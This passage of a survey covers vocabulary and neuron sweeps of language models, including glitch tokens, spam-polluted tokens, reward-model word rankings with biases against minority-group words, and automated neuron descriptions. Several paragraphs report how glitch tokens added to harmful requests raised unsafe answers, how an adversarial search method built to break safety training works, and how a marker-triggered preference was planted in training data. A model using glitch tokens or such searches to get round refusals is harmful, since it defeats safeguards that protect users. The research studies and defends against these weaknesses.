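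The next group up in GPT-OSS-120B contains a dense cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery spam, with phrases that mean "daily lottery" and "lottery god". It also contains a token that Japanese users had already reported as a glitch, which is encouraging but is only one known case. The sweep ranked every token by its weights, but Miyashita didn't prompt the model with the candidates to see which ones fail, so nobody knows what share of the 9,819 the model would be unable to repeat.

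Miyashita also distinguishes under-trained tokens from offensive ones. An under-trained token has weak weights because it appeared too rarely in the training text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same decomposition turned up vocabulary that Miyashita judged too offensive to print among the strongest directions of the output matrix, which suggests that the training text contained a lot of it. The model probably handles those tokens well, and they would pass a repetition test. The offensive clusters were present both before and after the training that turns the model into an assistant. Miyashita did not publish the tokens, so readers have to take the description of them largely on trust.

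### Gambling spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

People had noticed the spam tokens earlier, because OpenAI introduced this vocabulary with GPT-4o and kept it for later models, including GPT-5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had experts label every token in the vocabulary that has more than two Chinese characters. The experts judged 773 of the roughly 1,660 tokens (46.6%) to be polluted. Of these, 459 concern gambling, 219 concern adult content, and the rest concern unofficial game servers, video sites and odd phrases. The sweep covers every such token, but it relies on people to judge what each one means. Some of the tokens look innocent, like one that means "green grass" and is also the name of a pornographic app.

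Models with the polluted tokens in their vocabulary also often fail to repeat them. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96% of normal Chinese tokens but 54% of the polluted ones, and GPT-4.1 repeated 97% and 52%. GPT-4 Turbo repeated both groups perfectly. Its older vocabulary lacks these tokens, so it received the same strings split into shorter, more familiar pieces. The models differ in other ways, but this is good evidence that the failures come from the tokens rather than the phrases.

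The reason the models learned these tokens so badly is less clear. Zhang and colleagues think that the spam was common in the first phase of training and absent from the later phases. They point to a Chinese news page in a public web collection where one gambling token appears 67 times, all at the top and bottom. A model trained on such pages would learn little except that one spam phrase follows another, which would fit its tendency to answer one spam token with others. But one web page is weak evidence. The weak output rows in GPT-OSS-120B better fit the older explanation that the spam was in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, and that filtering removed most of it before training. Both explanations could be partly true.

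Byte-pair encoding adds frequent strings early, so a token's ID gives a rough idea of how common it was in the text used to build the tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues also use these IDs to estimate that pages related to one adult-film performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. But the IDs reflect only the tokenizer's text, and the model's own training text may have been much cleaner.

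### Every token of ten models

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest and most recent of these sweeps. It tested ten open models on every token in their vocabularies, using the same three tasks as Li and colleagues, which were to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The ten vocabularies total 1.84 million entries, so the sweep required about 5.5 million prompts. Each model failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of its tokens. The table shows results for five of the models under three definitions of failure.

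| Model | Vocabulary | Fails to repeat | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails any task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 29,560 (11.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
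| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 (13.8%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

Tang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat 11,733 tokens, while Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in its close relative, Llama 3 8B. Some of the gap comes from filtering, since Land and Bartolo tested only 2,540 of Llama 3 8B's tokens, but most of it probably comes from their different criteria for failure. Tang and colleagues required a byte-for-byte match in the model's most probable answer to one prompt. A fragment fails that test if the model completes it to a familiar word, and a token may fail if the model drops its leading space. Land and Bartolo confirmed a token as under-trained only if the model's probability of producing it stayed under 1% in three different prompts. Tang and colleagues also included partial characters, which Land and Bartolo had set aside.

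Missing training text can't explain all the failures. The two Llama models have the same vocabulary, and Meta presumably trained them on much the same text, yet the 8B model fails on 6,148 more tokens than the 70B model. So at least 28% of the smaller model's failures are on tokens that the larger one handles correctly. The smaller model probably knows many of these tokens tolerably well but lacks the ability to spell or count reliably. The repetition column is the closest match for under-trained tokens, but even its figures are likely to be several times too high.

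This sweep covered the full vocabulary but used only one prompt per task. Answers were limited to 64 tokens, and the Qwen models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Retesting the failed tokens with differently worded prompts, as Wu and colleagues did, would shorten the lists of defective tokens.

GlitchPatch is mainly meant to repair glitch tokens, but its repairs also provide evidence about the cause. It leaves the model unchanged and replaces each known glitch token's ID in the tokenizer's output with a sequence of normal tokens that spell exactly the same text. It chooses the sequence beforehand by testing up to eight promising candidates on a separate set of prompts. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average. Some of that success is unsurprising, because shorter pieces make it easier to spell a string or count its characters even when the original token is well trained.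 But the swap also fixed 82% of the tokens that had failed the repetition task, where shorter pieces give no such advantage, so the strings themselves evidently didn't cause those failures.

Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, the glitch token "rastructure" is an intermediate step in forming the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule, the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces and the model began to fail on it. Across the vocabulary, the share of failing tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. Developers therefore can't simply remove intermediate tokens from a finished model, even when the model never needs them as input.

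To see whether the failures matter outside the three tasks, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and tested them in questions about named things, exact copying and code completion. The models failed at least one of these tests on 71% of the tokens. Average accuracy rose from 45% to 68% after the repair, so the tokens caused a good part of the errors, but far from all of them.

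They also added glitch tokens to 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of these requests before the repair and 6.1% after it. The text was identical and only the token IDs differed, so under-trained or badly learned tokens can weaken a model's refusals. This test used selected tokens and requests, and the full sweep of 5.5 million prompts did not measure this effect, so we still don't know which tokens weaken refusals most.

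There is much less evidence about the leading closed models. Tang and colleagues cite a bug report about GPT-6 and a forum post about Claude Opus 5 as signs that glitch tokens persist, but these are individual sightings. Outsiders can still sweep a closed model by prompting it, as Rumbelow and Watkins did with GPT-3, if the developer publishes the list of tokens.

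## What have vocabulary sweeps found in reward models?

A sweep of a reward model ranks the whole vocabulary, whereas the sweeps for defective tokens divide it into tokens that pass a test and tokens that fail. The ranking is worth knowing because developers train chatbots to earn high scores from reward models.

Building a reward model starts with pairs of responses. People, or sometimes other models, read a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. The developers take an existing language model and replace its output matrix with a small layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a whole response y. They then train it to give chosen responses higher numbers than rejected ones. Most of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* presents as the standard way of turning comparisons into scores:

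P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses score one point apart, this gives the higher one a 73% chance of winning. At two points the chance is 88%.

A reward model scores each response separately, so Llama 3's 128,256 tokens need only one run each, even though they form about 8.2 billion pairs. Scores also prevent circular rankings, whereas a judge that only compared pairs could put A above B, B above C and C above A. But as RLHF Book points out, the score mixes helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the raters' own tastes, so a low score doesn't show which of them caused it.

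Training also leaves the scale of the scores partly arbitrary. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, note that the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score under one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. So the order of tokens under one prompt is meaningful, but a raw score of 3 under one prompt can't safely be compared with a 5 under another.

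### Ten models and one question

In 2025, Christian, Kirk and colleagues swept ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Four derive from Gemma 2 and six from the Llama 3 family, and all ten ranked well on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. They had each model score every token as the reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a method they call exhaustive token search. This takes about 1.8 million runs across the ten models.

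In all ten models, the scores had a positive skew, meaning that most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. Skewness is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, and it ranged from 1.76 in one Llama-based model to an almost symmetrical 0.07 in one Gemma-based model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues think a positive skew may suit reward models, because training pushes a chatbot towards the highest-scoring responses, where fine distinctions matter most.

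The models differed in which tokens they scored highest. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from Gemma 2 2B and one from Llama 3.2 3B. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "freedom". The Gemma-based model also ranked "sonder" near the top, a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

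The two models' lowest-scoring tokens differed even more. Words for violence, slurs and profanity filled the bottom of the Gemma-based list, while the bottom of the Llama-based list was mostly fragments of code such as ".assertFalse". Christian, Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the first model was trained for harmlessness and the second for helpfulness. That is a guess, and both models were trained on the same preference data, which counts against it unless the two base models learned different things from the same examples.

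Both models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, both neutral words and slurs. In the Llama-based model, a plural noun for gay people got the second-lowest score, below almost all the broken code. The suggested explanation is that such words are overrepresented in unsafe or rejected training examples, so the model learned to give the words themselves low scores. Hate-speech detectors have had the same problem with words like "Muslim" and "mosque". This explanation is hard to confirm because the training data is poorly documented. Any group of people is also an odd answer to the question, so these scores are best compared with those for majority groups.

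Kendall's τ measures how closely two models' rankings agree, as the share of token pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Every pair of models had a positive τ, but the values varied widely. Sharing a base model alone explained about 27% of the variation in agreement. Similarity in RewardBench rank was a much stronger predictor. With both in the same regression, its coefficient was 0.69, compared with 0.05 for sharing a base model. Ten models make only 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them, so this analysis is weak evidence of how much the base model matters, and the later training experiments are better evidence.

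### Positive, negative and common words

Christian, Kirk and colleagues compared the models' scores with AFINN-111, a list of words that people had rated for sentiment from −5 to 5. Positive words generally scored higher, as they should when the prompt asks for the greatest thing ever. Scores also differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. Eight of the ten models showed this difference when the prompt used "greatest", and nine did when it used "best".

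When the prompt was "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?", negative words scored higher and, on average, the steeper slope moved to the negative side. Only five of the ten models showed this reversal individually, so the result is much less reliable.

The ranking for "worst" isn't the reverse of the ranking for "best" either. Many tokens score badly on both questions, which makes sense because a fragment of code, for example, is a poor answer to both. A few tokens score well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and, again, "sonder".

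Christian, Kirk and colleagues worry that asking raters which response is better, and never which is worse, makes reward models less sensitive to bad responses. In the Bradley–Terry loss, "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" are the same data, so the wording could matter only if people choose differently when asked for the worse response. Psychologists have found this effect in some decisions.

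Common English words also got higher scores than rare ones. But pleasant words tend to be common, so the researchers repeated the analysis while controlling for sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant bonus for common words.

| Question | Without controlling for sentiment | Controlling for sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
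| "greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

For "best", most of the apparent bonus for common words was a bonus for positive words, but for "worst" the bonus for common words largely remained. Christian, Kirk and colleagues compare it to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often, and suspect that it comes from the underlying language model. Alternatively, raters may prefer familiar words, in which case the reward model has learned their preference correctly.

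### Comparison with human rankings

Christian, Kirk and colleagues checked the rankings against data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. The site turns these choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The data contained 1,805,124 comparisons of 7,530 items by 12,515 users.

The researchers had the ten reward models score the website's items, which average two words each, instead of the vocabulary, as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" Agreement with the human ranking of these items averaged τ = 0.29, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, this means a typical model and the human ranking put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The models agreed more with one another, averaging τ = 0.55.

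| Item | Human rank | Average model rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. The models' rankings agreed weakly with people's for the 100 items people ranked highest (τ = 0.19) and even more weakly for the 100 they ranked lowest (τ = 0.08). People ranked the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it considerably higher.

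EloEverything is a rough measure. Its users are volunteers who see pictures with the items, and "Which do you rank higher?" isn't quite a question about greatness. Some items had only six comparisons. The human rank of gravity could reflect users' interest in physics, and there is some reason for a model trained to rate chatbot replies to score sexual topics low. The gap of more than 6,000 places for "Black people" is harder to justify, and it is consistent with the low scores for group names in the vocabulary sweep. Elle's *Reward Model Perspectives* also found reward models poorly aligned with several demographic groups' opinions on controversial topics.

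### Longer replies by guided search

Gemma's 256,000 tokens make about 65 billion two-token replies, so Christian, Kirk and colleagues searched for extreme scores instead of scoring every reply. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers had developed to find text that breaks chatbots' safety training. The program starts with a string of tokens, uses the reward model's gradient to pick promising replacements, tests them and repeats. It can find strings with very high or low scores, but it can't rule out that others score even higher or lower.

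On the small Gemma-based model, "LIFE" between formatting marks scored 9.4 as an answer for the greatest thing. A longer high-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The lowest single token had scored about −9.6, while a long string of code fragments scored −17.0. Some top-scoring replies were ungrammatical, which suggests that grammar depends largely on the chatbot being trained rather than on the reward model.

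The search also found the name of a religious group in low-scoring replies to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions. This looks more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all than a sign that the model merely treated the name as something bad, since the name should then have scored well as an answer to "worst".

### Agency and communion

The split between "love" and "freedom" came from two models and one question. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the split was part of a wider pattern. It used 54 versions of the question, varying the adjective, the ending ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and the request for one word. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

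They also replaced hand-picked examples with two word lists from psychology. The Big Two list contains words about *agency*, meaning individual goals and ability ("success", "freedom"), and about *communion*, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). The other list covers five moral themes: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. To keep the task manageable, they scored only words from these lists under the 54 questions, so the new data covers many more prompts but much less of the vocabulary.

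Among the same ten reward models, the Llama-based ones ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. When the question was about the worst thing, both differences reversed, which suggests that the models were responding to the question and not just to the words. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, or about four-tenths of a standard deviation. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap heavily.

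The preference for agency is also only relative. In the vocabulary that the two families share, Christian and colleagues found that the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so communion words were still more common.

The results for moral themes were less clear. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care words clearly reversed for negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity words kept the same direction whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing, so they may reflect something about the words other than how good the models rate the ideas.

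The Gemma-based and Llama-based models also differ in size, developer and training method, which complicates the comparison. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. To show that the base model was responsible, Christian and colleagues had to look at the base models themselves and then train new reward models under matched conditions.

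### The reward implied by two language models

The probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns from the Big Two list showed the same split, in both the pretrained and chat versions. Christian and colleagues then went beyond the word list by treating the difference between two language models as a reward model.

Suppose a developer trains a language model π₁ to earn a reward r, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The ideal result is a new model π₂ with

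π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)] + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. This *implicit reward* is defined even if neither model was made from the other, as long as both give every token a nonzero probability. A researcher can therefore ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The sweep takes only one pass through each language model.

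The raw log-ratio works badly in practice because of tokens that neither model would ever say. Suppose a scrap of code has probability 10⁻²⁰ in Gemma and 10⁻¹² in Llama. Its log-ratio is 18.4, while "Freedom", with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, would get only 1.6. The code would top the list even though no user would ever see the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability in the two models, p and q:

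score(y) = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

In the example, "Freedom" now gets 0.48 and the code about 0.00000000001. Swapping the two models reverses the ranking and changes nothing else.

To test this mixture-weighted score on a difference they had created, they trained Gemma 2 2B to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original model. The score ranked those ten words as its top ten. Three of the seven other formulas they tried did too, but only one of those three did equally well when the prompt format changed, and that formula's ranking depends on which model comes first.

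For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" came first out of 85,517 shared tokens, with a score of 0.50. "Love" came second from last, at −0.39, and the pair of asterisks that starts bold text came last, so the biggest difference between the two models on this question was a formatting habit. The high scorers also included "Cur", "Har" and "Lib", presumably the beginnings of "curiosity", "harmony" and "liberty", because a one-token sweep catches only the first piece of such answers. "Harmony" is a communion word, but it is on the Llama side.

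"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, using models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the difference comes from the model family rather than size. The gap generally grew with size, but that could be partly because larger models put more probability on their top answer, which raises the score by itself.

### How much preference data removes the difference

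Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical data and settings for both. They trained one pair on about 77,000 preferences collected by the developer Skywork, and other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preferences from a separate collection. Every 1,000 training steps, they saved each model and swept its entire vocabulary with the "greatest thing" question.

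In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma-based model raised words such as "choice" and lowered "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy". The rankings of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through training, and the remaining gap lasted until training ended at step 9,578.

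More data narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, and the source of the data made little difference. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. But a reward model trained for the study from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one at 106,000 pairs. Two existing reward models from another developer still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the original language model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too.

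These runs support a causal claim much more convincingly than the comparison of ten ready-made models, because the preference data and settings were the same. However, the curves come from one question and small models. Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, who tracked how language models traded off values during preference training and likewise found that gaps between base models narrowed but didn't close.

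### From one word to a whole answer

There is little evidence that one-token scores carry over to the full responses that reward models mostly learn from and chatbots mostly write. Christian and colleagues point to the guided searches, which found similar themes in replies of two or more tokens. But those searches covered only one model and produced strings that no person would write. They also looked for extremes, so they are weak evidence of how the model compares two sensible paragraphs.

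*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* raises the more basic problem that reward models trained on full sequences aren't suited to scoring partial ones. This matters a lot for fragments like "Cur" or half of a variable name, which make up a large part of any vocabulary, and less for "freedom", which is a complete reply to a request for one word.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) reused the one-token method on ten reward models, including some built from the newer Qwen 3. Elle, who also co-wrote the agency and communion study, compared tokens found only in Standard American English texts with tokens found only in matching texts in other dialects, such as African American Vernacular English. Dialect tokens scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average. With full reasoning problems, which version scored higher depended on the model and the task. Algorithm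 problems scored higher in the standard version, while planning problems scored higher in the dialect version.

Elle concludes that preferences for isolated tokens can differ from preferences in full context. That is probably true, but this comparison doesn't test it directly. The token test changed the answer, while the full-context test changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. The full-context test also compared scores across two prompts, and the Bradley–Terry loss allows an arbitrary offset between the scores for different prompts. A direct test would keep the question fixed and write the same answer in both dialects.

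Two results from full answers support the worry that words naming groups change scores when they shouldn't. Kumar and colleagues found, according to Demir and colleagues, that adding a sentence such as "I am a woman." to the start of otherwise identical responses changed reward models' preferences. In Demir and colleagues' own test, a Skywork reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. Neither result shows that a word near the bottom of the one-token ranking will lower the score of a thoughtful answer that contains it.

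A one-token sweep can't reveal some flaws because they depend on the whole answer, so a reward model could rank its vocabulary reasonably and still have them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models chose structured responses 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time in tests that isolated those qualities. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues examined five strong reward models and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence.

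### From scores to a trained chatbot

Christian and colleagues argue that the differences near the top of the ranking will show up in chatbots, because training favours the highest-scoring replies. They didn't train a chatbot with the reward models to check this. The 2025 study was more cautious and left open how the differences would interact with the pretrained model and the penalty for drifting from it.

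In the formula for π₂, a reward multiplies a reply's existing probability by exp(β r), so its effect depends on how likely the reply already was. With β = 1, a five-point advantage multiplies the probability by about 148. This raises a one-in-a-billion chance to about one in seven million, which is still too small to notice, but it can easily decide between two plausible answers. The scores for "love" and "freedom" could therefore matter even if most scores in the bottom half of the vocabulary don't. If the chatbot and the reward model come from the same family, their leanings may also reinforce each other.

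Experiments on other kinds of preference differ in how much of the preference remained after reinforcement learning. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a preference for a distinctive style, such as a short run of emojis, in 1% of the training data. The style was meant to appear only when a document contained a certain marker. Reinforcement learning weakened the planted preference but didn't erase it. On one dataset, their test identified 67% of the models trained on the marked documents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Demir and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning widened gaps in answer quality between prompts that differed only in race or gender, even as average quality rose.

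The two results don't contradict each other, because one concerns a rare artificial habit and the other a broad pattern that the language model may already have had. Neither involves agency or communion. A fairly simple missing experiment would be to train copies of one language model on a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model, and compare how often their ordinary, full-length answers appeal to freedom and to love.

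## What have descriptions of every neuron found?

A neuron sweep usually produces a short English description of each neuron, such as "terms related to reinforcement learning". People can't write hundreds of thousands of these by hand, so researchers have language models write them and then check how good the descriptions are. OpenAI did this for GPT-2 XL in 2023, using GPT-4 to write the descriptions, and later projects have built on its procedure.

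### How a description gets its score

To explain a neuron, a program runs a large collection of text through the model and keeps the excerpts on which the neuron's activation was highest. GPT-4 sees these excerpts, with the activation on each token rescaled to a number from 0 to 10, and writes a short description of what sets the neuron off. A language model then simulates the neuron. It sees only the description and some excerpts, and gives a probability to each number from 0 to 10 for each token. The average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities, is the predicted activation. The description's score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p:

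r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose a neuron responds to deadlines, and the test excerpt is "The essay is due Friday". The numbers here are invented, and the two right-hand columns show what a simulator might predict from two rival descriptions.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "deadlines" | Predicted from "schoolwork" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
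| The | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| essay | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| due | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Friday | 8 | 5 | 4 |

All three columns average 4. The score for "deadlines" is 70/√(88 × 70), or 0.89, and the score for "schoolwork" is 8/√(88 × 24), or 0.17. The score measures only how well the patterns match, so halving every prediction would leave both scores unchanged.

In Choi and colleagues' sweep of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the excerpts that most activated neuron 8,883 in layer 31 included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, an entry from a bug tracker, a Russian message about datasets and an Italian sentence about black holes. One candidate description, about stability and reliability, scored 0.08, and another, about technical information, scored 0.01. The highest-scoring description, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The excerpts contain "ABLE",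 "NOTABUG", "stabilito" and the Russian "наборов", so the neuron seems to respond to a spelling pattern across two alphabets, though a reader who noticed only "stabilito" could easily have concluded that it responds to the idea of stability.

A high score shows that a description predicts when a neuron fires, but not what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could be signalling to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter, or adding one to a count of sentences. The description and the score would be the same either way.

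### From GPT-2 to Llama

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or about one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and Choi and colleagues put the average score at 0.151. OpenAI reported that most of the well-described neurons weren't very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons.

A neuron may score low because it does something too complicated for a short description, because it follows a concept that people have no word for, or because GPT-4 described it badly. The last certainly happened with some neurons, because people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores also rose when GPT-4 had to produce counterexamples and revise its description. So the sweep covered every neuron, but its scores reflect both the neurons and the 2023 model that described them.

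Choi and colleagues improved the describer by training one model to write descriptions and another to simulate neurons. They also marked the strongly activating tokens in each excerpt instead of printing a number beside every token, a format the describer handled poorly. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each direction, positive and negative, of each neuron, about 23 million in all, and kept the highest-scoring one for each direction. The two directions are often related. For example, one neuron activates positively on "east coast" and "Eastern" and negatively on places around Seattle.

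The test excerpts for each direction were the 20 that activated it most in a held-out part of the text, plus five random ones. The random excerpts lower the scores of vague descriptions, which predict activity almost everywhere, even in text where the direction is inactive.

For comparison, one of the researchers described 100 randomly chosen neurons by hand, in one direction each. On fresh excerpts, the machine's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human's 0.55, and the machine's scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The comparison slightly favored the machine, because it wrote 25 descriptions per neuron while the human wrote about three, and the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions. Choi and colleagues therefore rescored all the descriptions with an ordinary Llama 70B model, using OpenAI's prompting method. The machine's descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34.

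In that second test, the score for the same descriptions fell from 0.61 to 0.38, which shows how much a score depends on the simulator. The two projects used different models, texts, explainers and simulators, so the gap between 0.151 for GPT-2 XL and 0.61 for Llama doesn't measure how much easier Llama's neurons are to describe. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may pick up cues in the wording of descriptions that mean nothing to a human reader.

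The 0.61 figure comes from the 100 hand-checked neurons. Scores for the full set are slightly inflated by the winner's curse, because they come from the same excerpts used to choose the best of 25 candidates. For 100 random neurons, scores on fresh excerpts differed from these by 0.04 on average. Across the full set, the average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the scores have two peaks, which suggests that short descriptions suit one group of neurons in those layers but not another.

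A much larger collection appeared on November 9, 2026. According to *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse the insides of models, it contains 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. That is about 19 times as many neurons as Choi and colleagues described. But even if each community explanation covered a different neuron, only 15% of the neurons would have one, so 8.6 million is probably the number of neurons a visitor can look up.

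### What the strongest activations leave out

The OpenAI and Llama sweeps cover every neuron, but the describer receives only a tiny part of the sampled text. In the Llama sweep, each candidate description is based on 10 to 20 of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly.

These descriptions leave out weaker activations, which can matter too. Choi and colleagues also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. The label may be right for the strongest activations but still mislead someone trying to work out why the model gave a certain answer.

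The sample can also miss a neuron's strongest activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents study and describe neurons in a Qwen model. A language model could use these descriptions to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes, which a handful of top excerpts could easily omit.

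### Comparing neurons with the vocabulary

Weights offer a way round the choice of text. If v is a neuron's vector of output weights and U is the model's output matrix, the product

z = vU

has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. A large positive entry means that the neuron directly raises that token's score when its activation is positive, and a large negative entry means that it lowers it.

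*Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* scores how well every neuron in a small Llama model lines up with every token in its vocabulary. With 131,072 neurons and 128,256 tokens, that makes almost 17 billion scores, none of which requires running the model on a text. In layer 13, the tokens that line up best with neuron 6 are " coming", " Coming" and close variants, with a top score of 0.312. Neuron 14 lines up with spellings of "det". The best matches for neuron 0 are "hazi", "unders" and " Lak", with a top score of only 0.080. Every neuron has some highest-scoring token, so a top token means little unless its score is well above the rest.

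Only a minority of neurons are clear cases, and most of those are in the later layers. We would expect this skew toward later layers even if early neurons had equally clear functions, because the product vU leaves out every layer after the neuron, and early neurons have more layers after them. A random-looking list for an early neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has no clear function.

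Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, go further and try to split a neuron into parts. Their method, ROTATE, relies on kurtosis, which measures how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

K(z) = average of ((zᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴

where μ is the mean of the scores and σ their standard deviation. For a bell curve K is 3, and it is much larger if a vector strongly affects a few tokens and barely touches the others. Neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept tend to have high kurtosis. In one Llama model, the median such neuron ranked above 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

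ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a nearby vector v whose token scores have higher kurtosis. It minimises

−λ · log(1 + K(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards kurtosis, the others penalise moving away from w, and λ sets the balance between them. The program then hides the tokens that made v stand out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels. The program hides known glitch tokens from the start, because their embeddings are unusual and the search would otherwise keep returning to them, so the comparison leaves out a few tokens.

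Although the channels can be found without any text, Avrahamy and colleagues used text to test them. They sampled 100 random neurons from each of two layers in two models, 400 in all. A language model wrote a description of each channel from its top tokens and some activating excerpts, then wrote 40 new texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the texts that fitted. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% for features from sparse autoencoders and about 20% for channels chosen at random. Removing a channel from the weights shut off the neuron's response to the matching texts and left its other responses almost intact, which is stronger evidence that the channel is a real part of the neuron.

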